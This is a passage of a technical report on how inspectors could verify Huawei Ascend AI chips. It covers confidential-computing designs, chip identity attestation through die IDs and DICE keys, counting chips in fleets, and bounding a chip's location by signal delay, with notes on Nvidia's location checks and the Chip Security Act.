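The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference, so independent reviewers examined it. They noted that the code will not be public and that the team had tested only fairly small language models. Without the code, outsiders can check the argument but can't repeat the experiment. The prototype is good evidence that an Ascend chip from 2019 can protect a model from its host with changes to the firmware, the driver and the software that connects AI programs to the chip, but no new hardware. It is much weaker evidence that the design would withstand an expert attack.

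### Huawei's NPU TEE

The NPU TEE in Huawei's white paper has the same basic aim as GuardAIn. The NPU is the boundary of trust, and the host's operating system, drivers and AI software are outside it. A "TEE extension component" connects the NPU to a trusted bus and isolates its memory. Huawei does not say whether this component is a circuit, firmware or both. If it is a circuit, chips made without it could not get this version of the NPU TEE through an update.

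The protected memory holds the user's input, the model's weights and the intermediate results, including the KV cache, where a language model stores results from earlier in the conversation. When one user's task ends, the NPU clears and releases the memory before starting another user's task. Otherwise, the next user might find parts of the previous conversation.

Clearing memory lets customers take turns on a chip. Huawei does not claim in this passage that two customers can use a chip at the same time. It also does not mention task attestation, so it is unclear whether the NPU TEE checks the task list or trusts the software that prepares it.

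An inspector would be most interested in the measurement report, which contains the NPU's identity and its "security status". The NPU produces the report with the help of its root of trust, and a remote party can use it to check the NPU's software. CoDA has no equivalent. But the white paper does not specify the report's format, which key signs it or what "security status" means, so the status might be a detailed list of firmware hashes or a single word. Huawei's documentation of the Ascend 950's attestation functions is better evidence of what such a report could contain.

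Huawei also describes access controls for the "next-generation Ascend platform", which in September 2025 probably meant the Ascend 950. A list of permitted actions limits what the cluster management software can access and which network ports it can use. The platform also keeps user-written operators away from risky driver functions. This protects the NPU from users' code, which matters when users share a chip.

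### Joining the two processors

In practice an AI service uses both processors. The Kunpeng might receive and prepare a prompt, while the Ascend runs the model. If only one of them has a TEE, the data is exposed as soon as it reaches the other.

Huawei's proposed solution is a joint platform, which it calls "A+K" for Ascend and Kunpeng. A cVM protects the data on the Kunpeng, the NPU TEE protects it on the Ascend, and an extended security protocol protects the bus between them. Each processor has its own root of trust, and both measure their software for remote attestation.

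An inspector would then receive evidence from both chips, which would be an improvement on evidence from the Kunpeng alone. The two reports would also need to be linked. Otherwise, an owner could combine a report from a cVM in one server with a report from an NPU in another, and the inspector would wrongly conclude that the cVM and NPU worked together. Huawei mentions a "cross-device trust transfer protocol", which may be meant to link them, but does not describe its messages.

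The joint platform goes well beyond the device passthrough in Huawei's product manuals because it requires the two processors to establish trust in each other. According to the manuals, passthrough does not support device authentication in either the virtCCA or the CCA version. Software inside the cVM could perhaps request the NPU's report and check it without support from the passthrough function, but Huawei does not document such a procedure in those manuals.

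### Tying a model to one chip with PMCC

PMCC (Privacy and Model Confidential Computing) adds another layer of protection against model theft. It disguises the weights, inputs and outputs with secret values that Huawei calls obfuscation factors. The NPU generates and stores these factors in its protected area. Each set belongs to a particular NPU, so the model won't run if someone copies the disguised weights to another chip.

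Huawei does not publish the method. A simple scheme shows how a chip could calculate with disguised numbers. Suppose a layer multiplies an input *x* by a weight *W*, and *R* is the secret factor. The system stores *W*/*R* and sends *xR*, so the chip computes

(*xR*) · (*W*/*R*) = *xW*

With *x* = 3, *W* = 8 and *R* = 4, an attacker sees an input of 12 and a weight of 2, but the product is still 24. A real scheme would use large matrices and have to disguise the output too.

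PMCC has two modes. In client mode, the user's software disguises each request and restores the answer, so the server never has either in readable form. In server mode, the server does this work, so existing client software needs few changes, but the user has to trust the server more.

Huawei reports an overhead of less than 1% when PMCC protects only the data, and around 5% when it protects the weights, with or without the data. Huawei does not name the model, chip or input length behind these figures, which prevents a proper comparison with the results for GuardAIn. Unlike GuardAIn, PMCC also covers the connections between cards. If the data can stay disguised while several NPUs work on it, the NPUs don't have to encrypt and decrypt it at every step.

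The drawback may be weaker protection, because Huawei's disguise has not been tested by decades of public attacks as standard encryption has. Huawei states that even an attacker with high-level system permission cannot recover the original data, but the white paper contains no proof or experiment showing this.

PMCC could help a developer enforce a licence, for example by allowing a model to run on 50 named NPUs and later revoking the factors for ten of them. The white paper also mentions mechanisms for auditing the process. An inspector could use any audit records only if the developer wanted the restriction. A company that trains and runs its own models could leave PMCC off, or use it to hide its models from the inspector.

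### What Huawei sells and what it describes

Huawei documents CoDA as a working product feature. It introduced direct connection of PCIe devices in virtCCA 1.2.0 and extended it in version 1.6.0 to a single Ascend 310P, which belongs to a different product line from the 910 series. Huawei also documents single-card support in confidential containers but does not name the chip. According to Huawei's *PF Passthrough*, device passthrough on the Kunpeng 950 uses the same PCIPC hardware.

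| Design | Evidence | Ascend hardware named |
|---|---|---|
| CoDA with PCIPC | Product manuals, release notes and published host code | A single 310P |
| GuardAIn | Research prototype with measurements | 910A with modified firmware |
| NPU TEE | White paper | None |
| Joint Ascend and Kunpeng platform | White paper | None |
| PMCC | White paper | None |

Huawei does describe one use of NPU confidential computing, in its assistant Celia. When Celia can't handle a request on the user's phone, it sends the request to the cloud, where the model runs in the "Ascend NPU confidential computing domain". If this is accurate, Huawei runs some form of the NPU TEE in its own data centres. Other companies still may not be able to buy it, as Huawei warns that what a customer buys may not include every feature in the white paper.

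The Celia example is also of limited help to an inspector. A cloud server must pass TPM-based remote attestation before it can receive a user's data, but Huawei does not mention a report from the NPU at this point. Even in Huawei's own showcase, the phone may be relying on evidence about the server rather than evidence from the Ascend chip.

Protection for whole clusters will take longer. In the white paper's final chapter, Huawei says it plans to extend confidential computing from single servers to SuperPoDs by building encryption and device authentication into the bus that connects the chips. Until then, the documented products can protect only a model that fits on one card, while the largest training runs need thousands of chips.

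## Reporting chip identity

An inspector tracking Ascend chips has to be able to tell them apart. Three things can serve as a chip's identity, and an owner could fake some much more easily than others.

A label is information that the manufacturer assigns to a card, such as its serial number. Ascend cards have an electronic label, a short record that management software can read. A die ID is a number that identifies one piece of silicon, or die. A device key is a private key that only the chip can use, and outsiders can use the matching public key to identify the chip.

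Suppose a company registers eight cards, then sells them and runs a program that imitates them. The program can report the right serial numbers and die IDs, because anyone who has read them can copy them. But if the cards' private keys never left the chips, the program can't use those keys to sign a new random number from the inspector.

| Identity | What it belongs to | What an imitation needs |
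|---|---|---|
| Electronic label | The card | A copy of the text |
| Die ID | The piece of silicon | A copy of the number |
| Device key | The chip that holds the secret | The secret itself |

### What host software can read

Programs on the host query and manage Ascend cards through DCMI, the DaVinci Card Management Interface. Huawei's *dcmi interface api v2* (2026), a file of C code, declares some DCMI functions, including one for the electronic label and one for the die ID. The label function takes a device number and returns a record. The die ID function takes a device number and a "die type", which suggests that one device can have more than one die ID.

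Neither function accepts a random number, so the correct output is the same every time. The output doesn't seem to include a signature either. Huawei's *dsmi common interface* (2025), which covers a related management interface, DSMI, defines the die ID as only five integers.

The answer also passes through Huawei's library and driver on the host, and the owner can make either return any five integers. Even a driver inside a confidential virtual machine would accept false numbers from an imitation card.

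Some identifiers can change in ordinary use. DSMI has a function that sets a card's MAC address, its hardware address on a network, and Huawei lists support for the function on the 910, the 910B and the 950. The device number is even less stable. For the Ascend 950, Huawei merged the older card and device numbers into one "logical ID", according to the *Interface List*. This ID is the device's position in the software's list, so device 3 may be a different chip after a repair.

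DSMI can also return the version of each firmware component, again without a signature. Another function returns the result of the last secure boot, but Huawei does not say which chips support it. The list of firmware components includes an HSM, the kind of isolated security module that could hold a device key. But the list covers several product lines, so it does not show which Ascend chips have one.

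These queries are still useful when the owner is honest. Huawei lists support for the die ID query on every main generation from the Ascend 310 to the 950, so a company could compile an inventory of its whole fleet today. An inspector could also compare inventories for duplicates, since if the same die ID appeared at two sites, at least one of the answers would be false. This check would fail if the owner had sold the original cards to someone who does not report.

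### How DICE derives a key

A manufacturer could store a private key in each chip to identify it. The Kunpeng root key supports DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a method that also ties the chip's keys to its software.

Suppose a chip has a secret *u*, a small first layer of software *L*₀ and main firmware *L*₁. *H* is a hash function, and *K* is a function that combines two values into a new secret and that nobody can run backwards. A typical DICE start-up has these steps:

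1. Code in the boot ROM hashes *L*₀, computes *c*₀ = *K*(*u*, *H*(*L*₀)) and blocks access to *u* until the next restart.
2. *L*₀ uses *c*₀ to generate an identity key pair, with private key *d* and public key *D*. The result is the same at every start.
3. *L*₀ hashes the main firmware and computes *c*₁ = *K*(*c*₀, *H*(*L*₁)). From *c*₁ it generates a second key pair, with private key *a* and public key *A*.
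4. *L*₀ uses *d* to sign a certificate for *A*:

   *t* = Sign(*d*, *A* ‖ *H*(*L*₁))

5. *L*₀ erases *c*₀ and *d*, then starts the main firmware and gives it *a* and *t*.

The manufacturer signs a certificate for *D* before the chip leaves the factory. When an inspector later sends a random number, the main firmware signs it with *a*. The inspector uses the manufacturer's certificate to check *D*, then *D* to check the certificate *t*, and then *A* to check the signed reply. *t* also contains a hash of the firmware, which the inspector can compare with a reference value.

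The design uses two keys because the main firmware is large and more likely to have flaws. An attacker who takes it over may steal *a* but not *d*, which is no longer in memory. Once Huawei fixed the flaw, the updated chip would have a new *a*. The stolen key would still work with its old certificate, but that certificate contains the hash of the flawed firmware, so a careful inspector would reject it.

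A toy version with small numbers shows which values change. Let *K* multiply its two inputs and return the remainder after division by 97. Chip A has the secret 29, its first layer has the hash 12, and its firmware has the hash 40. Then

*c*₀ = 29 × 12 mod 97 = 57

*c*₁ = 57 × 40 mod 97 = 49

An update changes the firmware's hash to 41. The identity secret *c*₀ is still 57, but the firmware secret becomes

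*c*₁ = 57 × 41 mod 97 = 9

| Case | *c*₀ | *c*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A, original software | 57 | 49 |
| Chip A, new main firmware | 57 | 9 |
| Chip A, original firmware but a new first layer with hash 13 | 86 | 45 |
| Chip B, with secret 30 and the original software | 69 | 44 |

After an ordinary firmware update, the inspector sees the same *D* with a new *A*. Chip B runs the same software as chip A but has different keys because its secret is different. A real system uses a cryptographic function for *K* because, with simple multiplication, an attacker who learned *c*₀ could work out *u*.

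The third case would cause trouble for a register of chips. Changing the first layer changes *c*₀ and therefore *D*, so the factory certificate no longer matches. The Open Compute Project calls this "certificate deactivation". It uses the term "anchor point" for the key in a device's hierarchy that receives an outside certificate. If the register used *A* as the anchor point, every firmware update would make the chip look like a new one. *D* is a much better choice, provided that Huawei rarely changes the first layer or issues a new certificate when it does.

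### The attestation functions of the Ascend 950

DCMI for the Atlas 350, a card with an Ascend 950 chip, includes the functions `dcmiv2_get_attest_evidence` and `dcmiv2_get_attest_cert`. They are the best documentary evidence that an Ascend chip on sale can prove its identity. Presumably, the first returns a signed statement from the NPU and the second returns the certificate or certificates needed to check it. virtCCA also uses separate calls for the token and the processor's certificate.

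Both functions, like the die ID query, run through host software. But if the NPU signs the evidence, the host can only withhold it or replay an old copy.

The *Interface List* gives the functions' names without their parameters, and Huawei's C file does not declare them. Before relying on these functions, an inspectorate would have to answer several questions, starting with whether the caller can supply a random number. If not, an owner could sell a card and keep replaying its old evidence. A timestamp in the evidence could limit this, but only if the owner couldn't set the NPU's clock.

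A signature over the random number and a public key would be enough to recognise a chip, but an inspector would also want the die ID, to link the key to a piece of silicon, and the firmware hashes, to know which code produced the reply.

The evidence should also include two security settings that Huawei defines in DSMI. One is the confidential-computing mode, which can be off, "normal" or "additional", with separate fields for the running and configured modes. This definition is firmer evidence of a protected mode on the NPU than the white paper alone, though Huawei does not list the supported chips there. The other setting determines whose signatures the NPU accepts on some software: the vendor's, the user's, a community's or a combination of these. It may apply only to user-written operators, but if it covers anything more powerful, an inspector would need to know its value.

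The format of the certificates is also unclear. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* shows how much a manufacturer can disclose. It describes the ConnectX-8 network adapter, which uses DICE with numbered levels of certificates. The first three are part of the device's software image, and the factory stores the fourth in write-protected memory. The adapter generates the fifth and sixth during start-up, and the sixth certificate's key signs the measurements. One request returns the entire chain. With the same information for the Ascend 950, an inspector could choose the anchor point for a register and tell which certificates change after an update.

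Huawei also marks whether each DCMI function is supported in different deployment scenarios. An inspectorate would most want the attestation functions to be supported inside virtual machines, because its own program could then run in a confidential virtual machine on the host, request the evidence, and send it out over an encrypted connection.

The same interface includes the key-revocation function, which may well revoke the keys that check firmware signatures. At worst, the DCMI function could let a host disable a chip's attestation key, but DSMI makes that less likely. DSMI also has a revocation function, which covers the chip and certificate revocation lists. Huawei lists it as supported from the 910 to the 950. DSMI has no attestation function, so the keys it revokes are probably those that check firmware signatures.

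### Do earlier chips have an equivalent?

The new DCMI functions work only on the Ascend 950. Earlier generations use an older set of functions whose names start with `dcmi_`. The older set includes data types for certificates and certificate requests, so some earlier products can probably hold a certificate. But those certificates may only secure ordinary network connections.

DSMI covers the older chips and has no attestation function. This is weak evidence that those chips can't attest, because DSMI also covers the 950 and has no attestation function for it either. Huawei may keep attestation in a different part of the driver.

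Huawei's white paper describes a signed measurement report for the NPU TEE without naming a generation, so it doesn't settle the question either. The Ascend 910A prototype is more informative about the hardware, because it derives its session keys from the chip's root key and firmware hash, much as in DICE. The 910A therefore has the main thing a device identity needs, a secret that the host can't read. The 910B and 910C likely have the same kind of secret, and if they do, Huawei could probably add attestation to them through signed firmware.

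### Global Trust Authority

openEuler develops Global Trust Authority (GTA), an open-source service for checking evidence from chips. The project's *AGENTS.md*, a guide to its code, lists the kinds of evidence GTA accepts, which cover both the accelerator and its host: Ascend NPU, virtCCA, Arm CCA, iTrustee, TPM and DICE.

GTA consists of an agent on the server under inspection and a service that runs elsewhere. Its modules suggest that an exchange works like this:

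1. The service issues a random number, and the agent uses it in a challenge to the device.
2. The agent loads a plug-in for the type of evidence, such as Ascend NPU, and collects the evidence.
3. A matching plug-in on the service verifies the evidence. Another module checks the certificates behind the key that signed it.
4. A policy engine compares the result with rules, for example that the NPU must run an approved firmware version.
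5. The service issues a signed token with the outcome.

The Ascend plug-in makes it much more likely that the two DCMI functions return something a remote party can check. The obvious design would have the agent call `dcmiv2_get_attest_evidence`, but openEuler's guide doesn't name the function or a chip generation. Developers have also improved how GTA generates policies for Ascend NPUs, so they are still working on this part. GTA treats Ascend NPU and DICE as separate sources, so it is unclear whether the NPU's certificates follow DICE.

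IETF's *RFC 9334*, on the roles in remote attestation, separates the verifier from the "relying party", which uses the verifier's result to make a decision. A bank's computer, for instance, might refuse transactions from a machine until a verifier has approved it. An inspectorate would be the relying party, but it should also run the verifier. If the chips' owner ran the GTA service, the owner would hold the key that signs the tokens and could issue a token for a chip that does not exist.

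Because the code is open source, an inspectorate could run its own copy, read how GTA checks Ascend evidence, and write a separate verifier for comparison. The second verifier would be worth the effort, since GTA's source files carry Huawei's copyright notice and a mistake in them could affect every chip. The project's automatic checks look for common coding problems in each change but do not run the tests, which developers are supposed to run themselves before merging their code.

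GTA can process evidence from a confidential virtual machine and from an NPU, but software would still have to bind the two reports. For example, the NPU could sign a hash of the virtual machine's token instead of a random number. This method would work only if the Ascend evidence can include a value supplied by the caller.

An older project, the Kunpeng Security Libraries, dealt mainly with the host. Huawei launched it as open source for its TaiShan servers in 2022, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *Huawei launches open-source Kunpeng Security Libraries project to enable trusted computing* (2022). The project concentrated on remote attestation, and its components turn a server's security functions into interfaces that other software can use. The software that checks iTrustee's reports comes from this project, as Huawei's *Feature Usage* shows. GTA extends the same idea to the chips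 that do the AI computation.

### Packages with two dies

The Ascend 910C contains two dies in one package, so a server with eight packages has 16 dies and a SuperPoD with 384 packages has 768. If a treaty limits packages but the inspector's software counts dies, a company within its limit will seem to own twice as many chips as it does.

Huawei's DSMI management software can count the chips in a machine and then the devices on each chip. Huawei lists support on the 910B, the 950 and the Ascend910_93, which is probably its internal name for the 910C. Another DSMI function splits an NPU's address in a SuperPoD into server, chip, die and device numbers. The die number in that address is a position, such as 0 or 1, and is unrelated to the die ID in the silicon.

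A device can also be split into virtual devices, up to 16 according to a limit in the DSMI code. A cloud company might do this to let several customers share an NPU. The number of devices the software reports could therefore differ from both the number of dies and the number of packages, even if the owner has altered nothing.

An inspector would do better to count device keys. To do this, the inspector would need Huawei to state whether each die in a package has its own key or both dies share one. If each die has its own key, the register would list two keys per package. The factory should record which two keys belong together, because only Huawei knows for certain which dies it put in the same package. Otherwise an owner could present the two dies of one package as two single-die chips, or claim that dies from two packages belong to one.

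### Chips that move

Companies often move cards between servers. The electronic label, the die ID and the device key should all move with the card, so the inspector would see the same chip in a different server.

Moving the chip to another board is harder and much rarer, since it requires special equipment. The die ID and the key stay with the chip, but the label probably stays with the old board. If the register contains all three, the inspector will find a known key with an unknown serial number and can ask for the repair record. With a register of serial numbers alone, the inspector would find only that one card is missing and another is unregistered.

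On the Ascend 950, a DSMI function can transfer a faulty device's role to a backup without moving any hardware. It uses the network addresses of both devices, and the caller sets a time limit of one second to two minutes. Anyone who identified chips by address might not notice the change, but a device key would reveal it at the next challenge.

Repairs also create a loophole, because a company could report a working chip as failed, register a replacement, and keep both. An inspectorate could require owners to return failed chips or destroy them in front of a witness. Huawei could also revoke the certificate of any chip reported as failed, but this would only stop the chip from identifying itself, not from training models.

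### Chips that never answer

Even with device keys, valid replies give only a minimum count, because an owner can leave a chip disconnected from the inspector's network.

Host software offers a few cross-checks. DSMI has one function that counts the devices it manages and another that also counts devices visible on the PCIe bus. If the first returns six and the second returns eight, two cards are plugged in but may not be responding to queries. DCMI can also report the state of an "out-of-band" channel, which probably connects the card to the BMC. The BMC could then provide a separate inventory. These checks help find faults and careless omissions, but a determined owner could leave whole servers out of the inspection.

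A full list of the chips that exist would help much more. Suppose Huawei's records show that it delivered 1,000 chips to a company, but only 960 of them send valid replies. The company would then have to explain the other 40. They may be broken, in a warehouse or switched off for maintenance, and an inspector could visit to check. Without the delivery records, the inspector would see 960 valid replies and have no reason to ask about the rest.

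### Which generations could identify themselves

The evidence differs a lot between generations:

| Chip | Unsigned die ID | Signed identity |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910A | Documented query | Research prototype with modified firmware |
| Ascend 910B and 910C | Documented query | Described only for Ascend NPUs in general |
| Ascend 950 on the Atlas 350 card | Documented query | Two attestation functions in DCMI |
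| Ascend 950 in SuperPoDs | Documented query | Probably the same functions |

Huawei's documented interfaces list attestation functions only for the Ascend 950 generation. The 950 could very likely report its identity to an outside verifier, and a test with one Atlas 350 card, a random number and a copy of GTA would settle most of the doubt. For the 910B and 910C, an inspector can currently rely on the die ID, but only if the owner cooperates honestly.

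A chip register needs information from the manufacturer as well as a function on the chip. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* lists three requirements for attestation: the vendor endorses each device's identity before shipping, the device produces signed claims in a standard format, and a verifier checks them against a policy. For a register, Huawei would have to provide each chip's public key or certificate when it ships the chip, along with a record of the die ID, package and buyer. Huawei's shipments in China in the first half of 2026 would have added only about 572,000 entries.

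To keep the entries correct, owners would have to report sales, repairs and scrapped chips, and Huawei would have to report any change to the first layer of software that gives chips new identity keys. The inspectorate would need to challenge each chip regularly, because a valid response in January does not prove that the company still has the chip in June. Whoever controls the root certificate could also add entries for chips that don't exist.

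Chips already in use are the hardest to register. Even if Huawei released attestation firmware for the 910C, no outsider would have a list of those chips' public keys. Huawei could compile one if it kept the right factory records. Otherwise inspectors would have to go to each data centre, have the approved firmware installed and record the keys on site. They would also need to confirm that each key came from a genuine Ascend chip, for example by checking a factory certificate. If the chips have no such certificate, inspectors would have to examine the cards physically before adding them to the register.

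## Reporting location

An Ascend chip's signing key works the same way everywhere. If a register lists a chip at a data centre in Guiyang and the owner ships it abroad, the chip can still sign an inspector's random number, and the reply looks the same as before. To find out where the chip is, the inspector needs a location report, which is evidence that links a particular chip to a place or an area at a given time.

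The simplest way to report location is for the device to send its own position. A server might read its coordinates from a satellite navigation receiver, or send a city name that an administrator entered. A signature shows which device sent the report, but the location may still be false. Satellite signals rarely reach the inside of a data centre, and an owner can feed fake signals to a receiver.

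The operator can also vouch for a machine's location. For example, a cloud company might sign a statement that a customer's virtual server runs in its Singapore region. This helps a customer who trusts the company, but it is much weaker evidence for an inspector who is checking the company itself. The inspector could at least compare the statement with the results of a visit.

Signal delay gives evidence of a chip's location that doesn't depend on anyone reporting it honestly. If a chip responds to a new query within a few milliseconds, it can't be on the other side of the world. The delay sets an upper limit on the chip's distance, called a bound, but doesn't give its exact position.

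### No position in Huawei's documents

Huawei's published documentation for Ascend and Kunpeng does not appear to describe any function that returns a geographic position. The *Interface List* for the Atlas 350 card names more than 80 functions, several of which concern a chip's position inside a machine or cluster, such as its slot or its links to other devices. This information does not show where the server is located.

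A few function names, such as `dcmiv2_get_device_info`, are too general to rule out a location field. Host software would read any such field, so its value would be no more reliable than a position the owner typed in. The main fields of the attestation token for Kunpeng's confidential virtual machines (cVMs) don't include a location either.

A passage in the storage chapter of the 2025 white paper is easy to misread. It describes two layers of authentication between storage servers and the customers who use them. The first checks certificates to establish who the parties are. Huawei writes that the second concerns "where are the communication parties and in what states are they running".

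The "where" refers to a software environment. In the second layer, the parties exchange measurement reports from their roots of trust and check that each is running the expected firmware, operating system and security policies. Huawei wants this check to catch a server that has a valid certificate but altered software. A storage server moved to another country with its software unchanged would pass both layers.

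### What Huawei Cloud vouches for

Huawei Cloud comes closest to providing a signed statement of location. Its servers use QingTian, a system in which a separate card controls the server and contains the server's root of trust. A customer can set aside part of a virtual server as a QingTian Enclave, an isolated environment that the virtual server's administrator can't look into. A program in the enclave can request a signed attestation document to show others what is running there.

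Huawei Cloud's *Attestation Document* (2025) lists the fields:

| Content | What it could tell an inspector |
|---|---|
| Security module's ID | Which module is involved |
| Timestamp | When the system produced the document |
| Up to 32 measurement registers | Which software is in the enclave, and the virtual server's ID |
| Signing certificate and certificate chain | Which authorities certified the signing key |
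| Optional random number | That the document is fresh |
| Optional public key and other data | Whatever the program in the enclave chose to include |

None of the fields is meant for a location. The program could write "Singapore" in the optional data, and the signature would cover it, but Huawei Cloud would not have checked whether it was true.

The certificate chain might reveal more about location. Huawei writes that each deployment of Huawei Cloud has its own QingTian certificate authority, the system that issues certificates for attestation. According to Huawei Cloud's *Document Signature Verification* (2025), a verifier follows the chain to a root certificate that anyone can download. Each deployment's authority is probably below that root in the chain.

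Suppose authority 17 serves only a data centre in Johannesburg. An inspector who found authority 17 in the chain could infer that the enclave was running there. But the inspector would need a list from Huawei Cloud matching authorities to sites, and Huawei's description of the system doesn't include one. It also doesn't define "deployment", which could mean a region, a single site or something else. Huawei gives isolation and security as the reasons for separate authorities, so it may not have meant them to indicate location. The root certificate contains the country code CN, but this refers to the company that issued it and would be the same for a server in Johannesburg.

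The inference would also depend on how Huawei Cloud issues certificates. If someone moved a server, its old certificate would still name authority 17. Huawei says the system can replace certificates every hour, which would limit this problem if the authority refused to renew certificates for servers outside its site.

Huawei Cloud could vouch for location much more directly. It already gives each virtual server a signed identity document, described in Huawei Cloud's *Cryptographic Attestation*. The document lists details such as the server's ID, private IP addresses and creation time, but not its region. The signature can cover a one-time challenge from a verifier. Huawei Cloud's *Obtaining ECS Details Using Metadata* (2026) describes a separate service that lets a virtual server look up its region and availability zone (a subdivision of a region), but the example reply is unsigned. Alibaba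 Cloud includes the region and zone in its signed identity document, and Huawei Cloud could presumably do the same with a small software change.

This would locate a virtual server but would not show which NPU the server was using. Huawei plans to fill part of this gap with xEnclave, which would combine a QingTian Enclave with protected environments on accelerators such as NPUs. Several roots of trust would check each device's identity and software, and the customer could then attest the whole group at once. If the evidence identified each NPU, an inspector could link the NPU to the location that Huawei Cloud vouched for. This would not cover Ascend chips in data centres that don't use QingTian.

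### A bound from signal delay

A delay measurement needs a trusted server at a known place. It works like this:

1. The trusted server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature.

The time on the clock is the round-trip time, or RTT. The signal has to cover the distance *d* between the server and the chip twice in that time. If *v* is the highest speed at which the signal could have travelled, then

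*d* ≤ *v* × RTT / 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a round trip of 10 ms means the chip is at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away. In a vacuum, light travels about 300 km per millisecond, which gives a bound of 1,500 km. The vacuum figure is safer, because an owner could send the signal over a radio link, where it travels almost as fast as in a vacuum. The fibre figure is reasonable if the inspector knows which cables the signal uses.

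The random number must be unpredictable, or the owner could have the chip sign it in advance and give the signature to an accomplice next to the trusted server. The key must also stay inside the chip, because an owner who extracted it could sign from anywhere. If both conditions hold, relaying the messages through another computer doesn't help the owner, because the random number still has to travel to the chip and the signature back.

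Signing takes time too. Each 5 ms of signing delay adds 500 km to the fibre figure and 750 km to the vacuum figure. The inspector can subtract this time, but only the part that every genuine chip is certain to need. If *s* is the shortest possible signing time, the bound becomes

*d* ≤ *v* × (RTT − *s*) / 2

Suppose the inspector believes that signing takes at least 5 ms and measures a round trip of 10 ms. The signal would then have spent at most 5 ms travelling through fibre, so the inspector concludes that the chip is within 500 km. If the owner has found a way to make the chip sign in 4 ms, it could be 600 km away.

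Measurements from several servers can narrow the area. Suppose two trusted servers are 1,000 km apart and each measures a round trip of 6 ms, after subtracting the signing time. If the signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, the chip must be within 600 km of both servers, in an area 200 km wide and about 660 km long. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit is 900 km and the area is 800 km wide and about 1,500 km long.

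An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer than it is. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near its declared site, but can't prove that the chip has left. Network congestion can also slow a reply, which raises the estimate of the chip's maximum distance. To reduce this effect, the server can repeat the challenge and use the fastest valid reply. If even the fastest of 100 replies is too slow, the inspector has a good reason to visit.

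Each result also describes only one moment, so an inspectorate would have to repeat the test often enough to notice a move.

### Which component could answer

Several parts of a Huawei server can sign a message, but most of them would locate something other than the NPU.

| Component | What its reply would locate | Who can delay the reply |
|---|---|---|
| NPU firmware | The NPU | The host, which probably passes on the messages |
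| BMC | The server board | Whoever runs the management network |
| iTrustee | The Kunpeng processor | Linux on the host, which passes on the request |
| cVM | The Kunpeng processor | The hypervisor, which decides when the cVM runs |

An owner could keep the Kunpeng server in its declared place and move the Ascend cards elsewhere. A BMC, a trusted application or a program in a cVM could then reply promptly and accurately about the server, but the inspector would learn nothing about the cards.

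A program in a cVM could try to solve this by sending its own challenge to the NPU and timing the answer. But Huawei's device passthrough does not check what is plugged into the server, so an owner could install an imitation card that forwards the challenge to a genuine NPU in another city. If the NPU's signing time varied between 3 and 8 ms, the program could mistake a remote NPU that signed in 3 ms for a local one that took 8 ms, because the 5 ms difference is enough for a round trip over 500 km of fibre. Timing the NPU from inside its own server is therefore useful only if the signing time varies very little.

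The switch into and out of a protected environment matters much less. In Xu and colleagues' tests of virtCCA, signals between virtual processors took a few microseconds, which would add less than 1 km to a distance bound calculated for fibre. Producing the signature probably takes far longer. Huawei's interface list gives no time for this step on any component, so an inspectorate would have to measure it on many chips, under light and heavy loads.

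The NPU itself is the best candidate for reporting location. The Ascend 950 has functions that probably return signed evidence, though it is unclear whether the caller can supply a random number. If so, an experimenter could measure a delay bound with an Atlas 350 card today. The bound might be too loose to be useful, because producing a full attestation report could take many milliseconds.

The NPU could reply faster if the slow cryptographic work were done before timing starts. The NPU and the trusted server could first agree on a secret key, with the NPU's signature proving which chip took part. The server would then start the clock and send the random number, and the NPU would reply with a message authentication code, a short tag. Computing the tag should take microseconds, and every 10 microseconds adds only 1 km to a fibre bound. The GuardAIn prototype on the Ascend 910A already combines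 a key exchange with such tags. A similar function for location therefore seems feasible in firmware, although nobody has shown how steady its delay would be on an Ascend chip.

### Chips that share a cluster

The function `dcmiv2_exec_ub_ping` probably tests whether one device can reach another over UnifiedBus, Huawei's connection between the chips of a SuperPoD. UB most likely stands for UnifiedBus, and a ping is a short message that a computer sends to test a connection. The function may not be a ready-made tool for measuring delay, even if it looks like one.

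At best, this would show that two chips belong to the same cluster. The interface list contains only the function's name, so it is unclear whether the function returns a delay. If it does, a round trip of 2 microseconds would mean the chips are no more than 200 m of fibre apart, but would not show which country they are in. An inspector who had already located one NPU could perhaps use the function to locate its neighbours. The NPUs would have to sign the results, because the host runs the function and the owner could alter its output.

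### Location checks for Nvidia's chips

Nvidia is further along. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It uses communication delays and server data to assess whether the chips are in authorised places, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

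Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond. An Ascend chip whose signing time varied by several milliseconds could not be located nearly that accurately.

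US law may soon require checks of this kind. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department set rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, either by checking their location or by monitoring inventories. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which was the last approval the sponsors needed for this step. As of 4 December the Act was not yet law.

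Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version of the Act would let Commerce choose periodic on-site audits instead of a delay measurement. Commerce would have up to a year after the Act becomes law to require a mechanism. Rehman also objects that the bill does not require audits to be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. This criticism seems fair, and it applies equally to visits that check Ascend chips.

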